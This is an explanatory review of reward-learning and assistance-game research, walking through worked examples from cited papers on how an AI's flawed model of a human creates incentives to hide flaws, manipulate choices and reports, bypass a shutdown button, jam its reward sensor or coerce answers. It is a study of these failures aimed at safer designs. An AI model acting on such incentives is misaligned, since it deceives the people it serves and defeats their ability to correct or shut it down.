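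Suppose the robot gives θ₀ and θ₁ a probability of 0.5 each, and the client tears down any house with visible flaws. Building openly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 whatever the robot believes about her. The value of hiding flaws depends on the human model:

| What the robot expects if it hides flaws | How it interprets her approval | Value of hiding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| She approves, because she cannot see them | As no evidence about her reward | −44.5 |
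| She rejects the house under θ₀ and approves it under θ₁ | As proof of θ₁ | 5.5 |
| She approves, because she cannot see them | As proof of θ₁ | 11 |

Only the robot in the last row hides the flaws. It forecasts her behavior exactly as well as the robot in the first row, and the whole difference of 55.5 comes from how it interprets an approval that it knew it would get. The robot in the middle row is wrong about her too, but it sees a 50% chance that she will reject the house, so it builds openly. (The participants described hiding flaws as the cooperative solution of the game. With these rewards, that is true for a robot that expects optimal play only if it already gives θ₁ a probability above 8/11, or about 73%.)

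### Circular choices and a withheld hint

In another case, a person has circular preferences. Offered two options at a time, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The robot decides which options to show her, and it considers two rewards equally likely. Under θ₀, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5. Under θ₁, A is still worth 0, but B is worth 5 and C is worth 10. Showing all three options carries a penalty of 1.

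A robot that knows these habits but interprets every choice as optimal can predict the result of each menu. If it offers B and C, she picks B, the robot concludes that θ₀ is true, and the result is worth 10. If it offers A and C, she picks C, which is better under both rewards, so the robot learns nothing and expects 7.5. If it offers A and B, she picks A, which is worth 0. If it offers all three, she picks A one time in six, and the average is 7.33. The robot therefore offers B and C, knowing beforehand that its belief in θ₀ will rise from 0.5 to 1.

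With the participants' numbers, however, the robot gains nothing from the jump. A robot that wrongly expects her to choose optimally would also show B and C and expect 10, because it thinks she will pick whichever is worth 10. The robot has a motive once the rewards are unequal. If C is worth only 6 under θ₁, the robot that expects optimal choices values the menu at 8, while the robot that knows she will pick B still values it at 10. The second robot would therefore give up as much as 2 more in reward than the first for a menu that produces the convenient answer.

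The participants worried that a robot would "learn" someone's values by showing her only menus where her choices agree with some fixed reward. They wanted it to stay uncertain and keep looking for other evidence about what she prefers, including what she would prefer her preferences to be. No single ranking of A, B and C fits all her choices, so the true answer is missing from the robot's list of possible answers whichever menu it shows.

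In the remaining case, someone wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but needs a hint, which the robot could easily give. The robot assumes she is an optimal player, who would need no hint, so if she gives up, it concludes that she never wanted to solve the puzzle. The participants argued that if giving a hint carries even a small penalty, the robot's best strategy is never to give one.

They gave no figures, so suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to want to solve the puzzle or to leave it alone. Satisfying either wish is worth 10, and giving a hint subtracts 1. Without a hint, she will give up whether or not she wants to solve it, so a robot with an accurate model values the hint at 9 and silence at 5. A robot that thinks she can solve the puzzle alone values silence at 10 and withholds the hint. So does a robot that knows she will give up but will interpret this as a sign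 that she wanted to leave the puzzle alone.

Here one wrong model is enough to cause the harm. The robot that overestimates her expects silence to reveal her wish fairly, and it misreads the result. The robot that foresees she will give up behaves the same way with these rewards but would behave differently with others. If solving the puzzle were worth only 4 to someone who wants to solve it, the robot that overestimates her would give the hint for a reward just above 1. The robot that foresees she will give up would require more than 4, since a hint might reveal a wish that is less rewarding to satisfy.

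The person in this case lacks a fact about mathematics. *When the AI closes a door it opens a window*, a post that builds on the colloquium's house example, describes another false assumption, that the human has access to a true reward function. People do not know their ideal reward function, and a robot that assumes they do will treat hesitation or a change of mind as information about θ when it may only show that the person has not worked out what she wants.

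### Distorting a report and decoding it

A robot with a single model has no motive to steer its learning, but it may still manipulate someone if it believes it can undo the effect on its evidence. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which an AI system garbles a person's instructions because it expects to decode them.

An operator has a preference L, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. A preference of 0 means that she wants the system to shut down, and the other two stand for different things she may want it to do. The system first decides whether to manipulate her. It then hears her report and chooses an action numbered 0, 1 or 2. Shutting down is always worth 0. Any other action has this payoff, where d₁ is 1 if the system manipulated her and 0 if it did not:

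payoff = 2 · [action matches L] + d₁ − 1

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without manipulation, the right action is therefore worth 1 and the wrong action −1. Manipulation adds 1 to each value.

If the system leaves the operator alone, she reports L accurately. If it then follows her report, it earns 0, 1 or 1, an average of 2/3. Manipulation shifts her report up by one step, with 2 wrapping round to 0. A system that models this shift correctly can subtract it, recover L perfectly, and earn 0, 2 or 2, an average of 4/3. It manipulates her because manipulation earns a bonus and, according to its model, loses no information.

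Suppose that manipulation actually shifts this operator's report by two steps. A system that subtracts one step is then always wrong. It picks action 1 when she wants it to shut down, action 2 when she wants action 1, and shutdown when she wants action 2. Carey and Everitt give the average payoff as −2/3, but their formula makes it 0, because the bonus for manipulation cancels the penalty for a wrong action. (Their text says this second operator reports accurately even under manipulation, which leads to the same total.) A smaller bonus restores the harm they intended to show. With a bonus b between 0 and 1, manipulation earns (2/3)(1 + b) if the system's model is right and −(2/3)(1 − b) if it is wrong. When b is 0.1, these are about 0.73 and −0.6. Leaving the operator alone and obeying her earns 2/3 in either case.

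Uncertainty about the operator protects her only up to a point. If the system gives a probability q to the model it uses for decoding, it prefers manipulation whenever

q · (1 + b) − (1 − q) · (1 − b) > 1, which means q > 1 − b/2

With the original bonus of 1, any q above one half is enough. With a bonus of 0.1, the system must be more than 95% sure. It isn't steering in either case, because it expects its posterior to equal its prior on average. But forcing Ana was unattractive because it lost information. Here the system expects to lose none, since it thinks it can reverse the distortion.

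Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game system shuts down whenever it should if it knows the person's preferences from its observations, can control whether it shuts down, knows what information she has, and she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. A wrong model of how she reports breaks the first condition. They propose a different design that maximises some reward subject to constraints. The system must obey a request to shut down, stay safe to switch off, and keep the person *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse for her. A system that did this would leave her reports alone. But the definition of vigilance includes her true utility function, which the system doesn't know, so designers would have to approximate it.

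### A list of rewards that omits the true one

The robot can also be wrong about which rewards are possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies how this error affects *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. In the paper's games, the human recommends an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot assumes that she recommends the best action, except for random slips in fewer than 1% of cases.

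The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. In 90% of cases the robot has the correct formula, but in 10% a programmer has made a sign error and the robot believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore takes the risk whatever she tells it. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, she receives −50, which contributes −2.5 to her average reward. Even if she received the maximum of 2 in all the other cases, her average would be −0.6.

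Giving the human a shutdown button along the risky path does not help. The robot can learn about θ from her order to stop, but under the faulty formula going ahead is better than stopping for both values of θ, so nothing it learns about θ could make it stop. If a programmer hard-codes the robot to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe option and then shut the robot down if it takes the risk anyway. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

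That repair fails if the robot can bypass the button. Under the faulty formula, a sensible person would press the button only by accident, and that small chance is reason enough for the robot to bypass it. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down, so the game is worth nothing. A reward equal to what the robot expected to get by continuing works if bypassing the button has some downside for the robot, but not if bypassing it brings even a trivial benefit.

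The faulty robot avoids the button to keep acting on a belief it already holds, so it doesn't need to steer its own learning. Its θ is fixed before the first move, but the person still can't teach or stop the robot.

Earlier theorems about obedience do not cover this robot. As Carey explains, Milli and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot which departs from the human's recommendations does no harm on average if its posterior over θ is correct. Such a robot can help by disobeying, because a person who sometimes errs does better when the robot corrects her. A robot with the wrong formula has an incorrect posterior that will not converge to the truth, so its disobedience can do her great harm. Carey points out that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, and a wrong discount rate could too.

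Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard that Carey calls policy mixing. The robot obeys for a set number of steps and then checks how accurately its model predicts the recommendations it has received. In Carey's game, this could expose the sign error. When θ is 1, the human recommends the safe option, which the faulty robot predicted she would do in fewer than 1% of cases. Carey objects that a system which guards against some kinds of modeling error remains incorrigible with respect to the others. A check on predictions cannot detect errors that leave the predictions accurate, and these can include mistakes about which parts of a person's behavior are irrational.

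### Why more behavior does not repair the model

A kitchen robot observes that Ana chooses coffee on 90% of mornings. She may love coffee but choose tea by mistake 10% of the time, love tea but choose coffee by mistake 90% of the time, or have no preference and choose coffee 90% of the time out of habit. Any given sequence of choices is equally probable under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. If the robot initially considers the second explanation 1% as likely as the other two combined, it will still do so after ten thousand mornings.

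Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, treated the problem in general. They split behavior into a reward function R and a planning algorithm p, which turns a reward into a policy. A person's policy π is then p(R), and the learner sees only π. For any deterministic policy it is easy to write down pairs that fit it perfectly:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
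- a planner that always picks the worst action, with the negative of that reward;
- a planner that follows π whatever the reward is, with any reward at all.

A robot that accepted the second pair would try to give the person the opposite of what a robot that accepted the first would give her. Both robots would pass any test of how well they predict her behavior.

New situations can settle other, more familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. If Ana chooses coffee from a menu of only coffee and water, her choice doesn't show how much she likes tea, but adding tea to the menu helps. Mindermann and Armstrong stress that no number of observed environments resolves the split between reward and irrationality. For example, a planner that always picks the worst action will do so on every menu.

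Mindermann and Armstrong rejected favoring simple explanations as a general answer, although it would seem to rule out the far-fetched idea that Ana gets her own breakfast wrong nine times in ten. They measured simplicity by the length of computer programs. A few more lines turn the shortest program that reproduces everything Ana does into a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly that. The true account of her desires and biases must also reproduce everything she does, so it cannot be much shorter than this false one. It may well be longer, because it has to describe her desires and biases separately.

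A designer can keep a robot from concluding that people want the opposite of what they choose by giving such explanations a tiny prior, which the data will never override. But the data won't correct a bad prior either, and in many less extreme cases the right prior isn't obvious. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists human irrationalities that do not fit a model of true preferences plus noise, starting with procrastination. Someone who plans every morning to exercise and watches television every evening may want to exercise and fail, or may want to watch television and enjoy making plans. Which account the robot adopts determines whether it books her a trainer or buys her a bigger screen.

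A person's beliefs are also unknown. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe inverse reinforcement learning as inferring both the preferences and the beliefs behind a person's actions. If Ana walks to a café that closed last week, the robot can conclude that she likes the walk or that she hasn't heard the news. Asking her would help only because the robot already assumes something about how her words relate to what she believes and wants.

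Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them by hand. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that one such project tried to learn the biases with deep learning because the usual assumption of optimal behavior was clearly false and specifying every human bias looked hard. Such a system still needs a starting point that it can't get from behavior. A designer might give it some tasks in which the person's goal is already known, or assume that people are closer to optimal than to any other simple pattern. Either assumption can be reasonable, but in both cases the designer, not the evidence, has decided what counts as a mistake.

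### How small an error can matter

No model of the human will be exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the robot's conclusions. Some errors change only its confidence. In a common model of human choice, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea to Ana and β is 1, she picks coffee on 73% of mornings. A robot that assumes β is 5 expects 99.3%. If it starts with even odds on which drink she prefers, it will be 99.3% sure that she prefers coffee after seeing her choose it once, when it should be 73% sure. It will still learn the right answer over more mornings, because she picks coffee more often than tea, but until then it has less reason to ask her.

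This kind of overconfidence can also make a robot rely on the wrong sort of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) compares a robot that assumes by default that people are rational when they demonstrate a task with one that learns how rational they are. The first robot infers the reward poorly. The second anticipates irrational demonstrations, so it asks people to compare two options instead and ends up closer to what they want. When people act very suboptimally, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if people are equally rational in both.

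Systematic errors can lead the robot to the wrong answer, and the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose the robot assumes that coffee lovers pick coffee on 55% of mornings and tea lovers on 45%. Ana loves tea, but she picks coffee on 55% of mornings because it is nearer, so the robot's figure for tea lovers is off by only 10 percentage points. After 100 typical mornings, the robot is 88% sure that she loves coffee. After 1,000, it puts the chance that she loves tea at about one in 500 million.

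Now suppose the robot expects coffee lovers to pick coffee 90% of the time and tea lovers 10%, and Ana, who still loves tea, picks coffee on 45% of mornings. The robot's prediction for tea lovers is off by 35 points for her, yet after 100 typical mornings it is practically certain that she loves tea. With enough data, the robot settles on the reward that best predicts her choices, as measured by the average log probability that reward assigns to them. An arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of her can change which reward it settles on when two rewards predict nearly the same behavior, but the robot can still find the right one despite a large error when they predict very different behavior.

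Guarantees about shutdown are similarly sensitive to their assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines three of them: that the game is played only once, that the human is rational, and that her feedback is free. Minor changes to these assumptions can make the optimal agent incorrigible. The paper also describes a class of nearly corrigible behavior that may still protect against the most catastrophic outcomes, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

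A small change in the model can remove a motive to steer as well as create one. The robot that hid flaws from its client treated her approval as proof that she liked manipulation. Suppose it allows that she might choose the wrong response with probability e. After one approval it gives θ₁ a probability of 1 − e, so hiding flaws is worth

11 · (1 − e) − 100 · e

This is less than 8, the value of building openly, when e is above 3/111, or about 2.7%. A robot that allows for mistakes 3% of the time would therefore build a single house openly.

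If the same robot builds two houses for her, allowing for her mistakes no longer stops it from hiding flaws. It knows she will approve both houses, and it treats her mistakes as independent, so it expects to end up 99.9% sure of θ₁. Under that later belief, each house with hidden flaws is worth about 10.9, and the robot hides the flaws in both. Its 3% error rate might be right for accidental slips, but the same concealment causes both approvals, so the second is not new evidence about what she wants.

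## 2016 to 2019: evidence the agent can corrupt

A robot with a correct model of how Ana behaves can still reach the wrong conclusion about her, because it learns from sensor readings, which can be false. A camera can misread a gesture, and a capable robot may be able to change the camera's output. Ana's true reward stays fixed in both cases. As when its model of Ana is wrong, the robot has a motive to falsify a reading only if it can foresee the false reading and will then treat it as genuine.

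### A chess agent that jams its own sensor

A *reinforcement learning* agent acts to maximise the reward signal it receives. If it can reach the sensor, it can do this by fixing the reading at its maximum, which researchers call *wireheading*. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that instead treats the signal as evidence about a true utility function. They found that this change alone does not prevent wireheading.

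In their example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, which both value the neutral position at 0. Losing is worth −1 under u₁, the true function, and +1 under u₂. The agent gives u₁ probability 2/3 and u₂ probability 1/3. It also controls its reward sensor, which it can leave alone or fix at 1.

The agent has two models. Model B forecasts which state s an action a will produce and which reading r the sensor will give there, and B knows that a jammed sensor reads 1. Model C interprets the reading as the true value of the state, whatever has happened to the sensor. The agent values an action by combining them:

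V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

If the agent loses with the sensor fixed at 1, model C leaves only u₂ possible, because only u₂ values losing at 1. Losing this way is then worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor. It knows beforehand that its belief in u₂ will rise from 1/3 to 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent using model C always behaves like an ordinary reinforcement learner. After a reading of r, the model keeps only the utility functions that value the current state at r, so the agent always expects a utility of exactly r.

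The motive arises because the agent forecasts the reading with B, which accounts for the jammed sensor, but interprets it with C, which treats every reading as genuine. If the agent used B for both, a reading of 1 from a jammed sensor would be equally probable under u₁ and u₂. Its beliefs would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing would be worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

| Action | Value with two models | Value with one model |
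|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensor working | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor working | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1/3 |

Taylor's heroin example has this structure. Everitt and Hutter did not recommend the structure without a further safeguard, but they gave a reason a designer might end up with it. A single model has to specify what a tampered sensor would report for each possible true value. They feared this would be too hard to define in most settings, because designers may be unable to tell from an agent's internal state whether it has altered its sensors.

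Everitt and Hutter expected agents that learn from behavior to have the same problem. For these agents, r is the person's action rather than a reward signal, and C contains the human model. Such a robot could play a recording of Ana choosing coffee to its own camera and then count the recording as her choice. Everitt and Hutter argued for this by fitting inverse reinforcement learning into their framework, without working through a case. Their argument holds for robots that forecast with one model and interpret with another, but it fails for robots with a single model because of the identity from the 2016 dispute.

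### Restricting the agent's actions

Their safeguard keeps both models but limits what the agent may do. An action is *consistency preserving* if the two models agree about the reading in every state the action might produce:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reading r

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because a reading of 1 has probability 1 under B but 1/3 under C. Losing with a working sensor passes, because a reading of −1 has probability 2/3 under both models. Everitt and Hutter proved that for any permitted action, the expected posterior on each utility function equals its prior, which is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. A permitted action's value therefore depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's current beliefs. Losing is worth −1/3, so the agent stays neutral.

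The agent can still learn under this rule. Everitt and Hutter compare it to opening a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like looking into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

Some tampering passes the test. Both utility functions value the neutral position at 0, so fixing the sensor at 0 there leaves B and C in agreement. Fixing it at 0 when the agent loses fails by Everitt and Hutter's definition, because C predicts a reading of −1 or 1, although they say it passes. The agent has nothing to gain from tampering that passes, and they argued that sensors rarely get jammed without deliberate effort.

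They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, inverted, fixed at the lowest reading (−3), or fixed at the highest (3). An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was fixed at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors. The designer had to supply two states known to be free of tampering, which the agent used to work out a prior over utility functions that matched its forecasts. Both the theorem and the simulation cover a single action followed by a single reading.

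Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extended the test to whole policies. A policy passes if, for every possible true reward, the learning component's current belief equals the belief the agent expects it to reach. This test can be too strict. In Armstrong's example, an agent that already knows the answer will be "cake" expects asking to move the component's belief from 0.5 to 1, so even an honest question fails. Everitt and Hutter suggested comparing the expected belief with what the component would come to believe under some default policy instead. An agent that uses one distribution for everything does not need the test, because all its policies pass.

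### Two rooms and a misread gesture

An agent with a single model can still rely on corrupt evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in an assistance game with two states. Suppose a robot pushes Ana's wheelchair between a study, s₁, and a sunroom, s₂. At each step it can take her to the study, take her to the sunroom, or let her steer.

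Ana prefers the study. When the robot lets go in the sunroom, she tries to leave and succeeds half the time. But glare in the sunroom corrupts the camera image, so the robot always sees her trying to stay. In the study, the chair moves the same way whatever she does, so her actions there don't reveal which room she prefers.

The robot considers two explanations:

| | Ana prefers | The camera in the sunroom | What happens when the robot lets go there |
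|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (true) | the study | misreads her | she tries to leave and succeeds half the time |
| H2 | the sunroom | works | she tries to stay and fails half the time |

Under both explanations, the robot sees Ana trying to stay and finds her in the study half the time. Each trial is equally probable under H1 and H2, so the robot learns nothing about which is true. Everitt and colleagues assume that the robot considers a working camera more likely than a faulty one. If it gives H2 a probability of 0.9, and being in the room she prefers is worth 1 per step and the other room 0, the robot values the sunroom at 0.9 and the study at 0.1. It keeps her in the sunroom permanently and earns 0 per step when it could have earned 1.

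Everitt and colleagues call this a wireheading state, because all the evidence in the sunroom suggests the sunroom is good. They report that AI safety researchers had disagreed, in informal discussions at conferences, about whether assistance-game agents are vulnerable to corrupt evidence. Some argued that such agents use their observations only as evidence about a true reward, so they have no incentive to corrupt them. Others argued that these agents observe only the human's actions, which are a function of the reward, so they are as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

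The example supports the first group's view of the robot's motive and the second group's view of the possible harm. The robot is making an honest error. It isn't taking Ana to the sunroom to obtain a convenient belief, because it expects its belief to stay at 0.9 in either room. It would still choose the sunroom if someone froze its beliefs. To steer its learning, it would need two models like the chess agent's, one that predicts the false image and another that treats the image as accurate.

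The robot can move the chair between rooms at will and Ana can't, but the error doesn't depend on this difference. If the chair drifted from the study to the sunroom by chance, the robot would still go wrong as long as it could hold her there and her behavior in the study gave no information about the sunroom. The error doesn't depend on the faulty camera either. A programmer's mistake could have the same effect if an automated system in the sunroom sent the signal for "stay" and the robot took the signal to be Ana's. So could a drug or propaganda that makes her act against her own preference in that one room. The camera version shows that the error can occur even if Ana is perfectly rational.

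The 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter formally defines the same distinction. It compares two plans that produce the same actions and observations of the world whatever the true reward is, but different data about that reward. An agent that values the two plans differently has a *direct* incentive to corrupt its data. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent with a single distribution over the world and the true reward values them equally. In practice it will usually prefer honest data, because honest data help it choose actions that suit the true reward. But it may still have an *indirect* incentive, as the robot in the sunroom does, meaning it prefers a course of action that happens to corrupt the data.

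An indirect incentive can sustain itself after an accident. In another of their examples, a simpler learner looks up rewards in a table of reports. One action adds a false entry to the table, listing the maximum reward for taking that action again. After taking the action once, the learner may repeat it forever, even though it never planned to change the table.

### Checking one report against another

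The robot could not have learned from its experience that the sunroom camera was faulty. Everitt and colleagues proved how general this difficulty is. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. They measure failure by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the truth.

If every true reward and every form of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but corruption produces the same reward readings. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. For example, a house robot gets its highest reading in the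 shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. It might suspect that reading and bake cakes instead, but without further assumptions the cake reading could equally be the corrupt one.

A second theorem adds assumptions that should help the agent: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. Everitt and colleagues showed that a Bayesian agent that uses observed reward only as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible. With n states that may be corrupt, its average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 when n is 100. An ordinary reinforcement learner can do equally badly. After exploring, the Bayesian agent settles in the state whose observed reward it thinks best indicates a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt. This is a worst-case result, so the agent may still do well in the worlds it considers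 likely. In the bad worlds it fails by mistake, and it never tries to produce a false reading.

The agent does better if it can learn about a state while in a different one. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives corrupt reports. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An agent that learns about each state only while in it would see a 0 in the first and a 1 in the second, and could rule out only that the true rewards are 1 and 0, respectively.

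If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the reward of every state in finite expected time, provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, in which case it takes a majority vote. The Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero in the long run. If at most one room is corrupt, the wheelchair robot would need to observe the sunroom's reward from three different rooms, or from one known to be safe. It can observe it only from the sunroom itself, but it could meet the condition if it could ask Ana in the study which room she likes.

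Everitt and colleagues consider assistance games a borderline case, because a person's action mostly reveals how she ranks the states she can reach soon. They expect stories, which can describe any situation, and careful human evaluations in a controlled laboratory to work better. The paper's results assume that whether a report is corrupt depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. A person who is wrong about the sunroom wherever she is would corrupt every report about it in the same way.

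Their experiments covered a different safeguard, for agents that have only a reward signal. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. They tested it on a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four good squares worth 0.9 each. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four good squares, Q-learning's observed reward averaged 0.92, but its true reward was only about 0.01. The quantilising agents earned a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38. The quantilising agents' results varied widely from run to run,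 since an agent that drew the corrupt square stayed on it. None of the agents learned from human behavior, so the experiments do not test how often an assistance-game agent would make the sunroom error.

### What a learner can want from its data

The 2017 results concern what an agent can learn. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a report that first appeared in 2019, examines what an agent has reason to do to its data. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes represent the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables, and whose arrows show what can affect what. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward.

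The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows in the graph from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from the variable to a reward also passes through a later action of the agent, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative for choosing that action. These rules can rule out an instrumental goal but not confirm one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

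Everitt and colleagues applied these rules to *direct learning*, their name for the design used in assistance games, where the data are whatever the person provides, such as actions or answers. They showed that under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the data is to make them more informative about the true reward.

The first assumption is that the data are *private* to the agent, meaning that they affect the world only through what the agent does with them. Suppose Ana's sister reads Ana's answers to the robot and uses them to decide what to buy. The robot then has a reason to influence the answers to change what the sister buys, even if it learns nothing from them. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar failure for an agent whose reward function is visible to other parties. The agent may want to change that function to convince them that it is inclined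 to cooperate.

The second assumption is that the true reward does not depend on the data. This holds in an assistance game but fails for a learner that defines its goal as whatever Ana answers.

The third assumption is that the data carry no information about how the world works. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the coffee machine still heats properly, and Ana complains whenever her coffee is cold. The robot may serve her a cup that might be cold to see whether she complains. It would then be shaping her responses to learn about the machine, and those responses may reveal little about what she wants.

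When all three hold, the agent has no reason to falsify a report to reach a convenient conclusion. Everitt and Hutter had earlier cited the data processing inequality from information theory, under which altering a signal can never make it more informative about its source. If the robot edits a recording of Ana's answer, it can't learn more about her from the edited version than from the original.

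The result covers only incentives that come from the data. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system garbled its operator's reports because manipulating her earned a bonus. That bonus came from the state of the world, so the result does not rule out the garbling. A direct learner may also damage its data by accident or as a side effect of pursuing something else it values.

### Forceful interrogation

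An agent can cause harm by making its data more informative. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates a person to learn more about her preferences. This agent does not favor any particular answer, so the protection against steering does not apply.

In the A and B example, learning Ana's true reward raised the robot's expected reward from 5 to 5.5. Suppose she refuses to say what she wants but would tell the truth under pressure. The robot will pressure her if it expects this to lower her reward by less than 0.5. Her true reward can include this loss, because an interrogation is an event in the world that she may dislike, but the robot is also uncertain how much she would dislike it. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the pressure would lower her reward by 2, and an 80% chance that she wouldn't mind at all, it expects a loss of 0.4 and pressures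 her.

How much pressure the robot will apply depends on how much the answer would improve its choice. If satisfying B were also worth 10, knowing the answer would raise its expected reward from 5 to 10, and it would sacrifice up to ten times as much reward to press her. The robot gains from forcing a truthful answer out of her because that gives it new information. It would gain nothing by editing her answer after she has given it.

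### Why the designer has to supply the human model

All of this depends on how the agent interprets its data. In direct learning, it uses a prior over true rewards and a *likelihood*, P(D | θ, s, a), which is the probability of data D if the true reward is θ, the state is s and the agent has taken action a. The likelihood includes both the human model and anything that might happen to the data before it reaches the agent.

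The agent can learn how the world responds to its actions, because it sees the state before it acts, the action, and the state afterwards, but it can't learn the likelihood this way. After a thousand mornings, a robot has a thousand records of the situation, its action and Ana's response, but none of them includes what she wanted. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent never observes the true reward or the rewards that follow from it, so the designer has to specify the likelihood. More records don't help, for the same reason that behavior can't separate a person's reward from her irrationality.

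One suggestion from the original work on assistance games is to derive the likelihood from the behavior of a roughly rational person who is trying to get the task done. Everitt and colleagues object that such a likelihood does not describe data the agent has tampered with, because that data need not look like anyone's rational behavior. Suppose the robot's likelihood gives Ana a 90% chance of naming her preferred drink, but a fault makes the microphone report "coffee" every morning. After five mornings, a robot that started with even odds will think she is 59,049 times as likely to prefer coffee as tea, whatever she actually said.

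This also makes the two-model design easier to arrive at than Taylor and Christiano assumed. The microphone's output is observable, so a separate predictor can learn that it will always be "coffee". The likelihood depends on θ, which no training record includes, so it stays as the designer wrote it. A designer who sees the robot forecasting badly may add a good predictor and leave the likelihood unchanged, which recreates the chess agent's two-model design. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter noted that designers find it convenient to build systems from separate components, and that full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable.

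Everitt and colleagues point out that a wrong likelihood can also make an agent dismiss a sound correction from its user, much as the wrong reward formula did in Carey's games. They discuss an alternative that avoids specifying the likelihood, in which the agent predicts what the user would have said if the agent had followed a harmless policy. They also suggest having the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to stop people from changing that process. If direct learning started to cause problems, the user could then replace it with a process that outputs whatever reward function is currently installed.

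## 2020: a reward defined by what will be observed

A designer who can't work out how Ana's answers depend on her true reward could leave that reward out and let her answers define the robot's goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue such a goal while still learning what it is.

They explain the danger with a reward that somebody writes down and puts in an envelope. If the designer tells an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, the agent can only find out what that person wrote. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent has a reason to steer, because it can put an easy reward in the envelope itself. The designer could remove that reason by referring instead to the reward that someone would have written in the coming hour if nobody had switched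 the agent on. The agent could still put its own reward in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested something like the first of these in 2014. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, people would write down their values, hide the envelope containing them, and leave an AI to infer what they had written from any available evidence.

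### Learning as finding out a fact

Armstrong and colleagues make the difference between the envelopes exact by describing an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history h. An *environment* μ gives the probability of each possible observation given the actions and observations that came before it, and the agent has a prior over environments. A *learning process* is any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R once the history is complete. The agent scores its policies as Dewey proposed in 2011, and the designer still has to choose P(R | h).

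Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if there is some distribution over rewards for each environment, P(R | μ), that satisfies this equation for every reward and every complete history:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The last term is the agent's posterior over environments. The agent's actions can change how much it learns about which environment it is in, but not which reward belongs to that environment.

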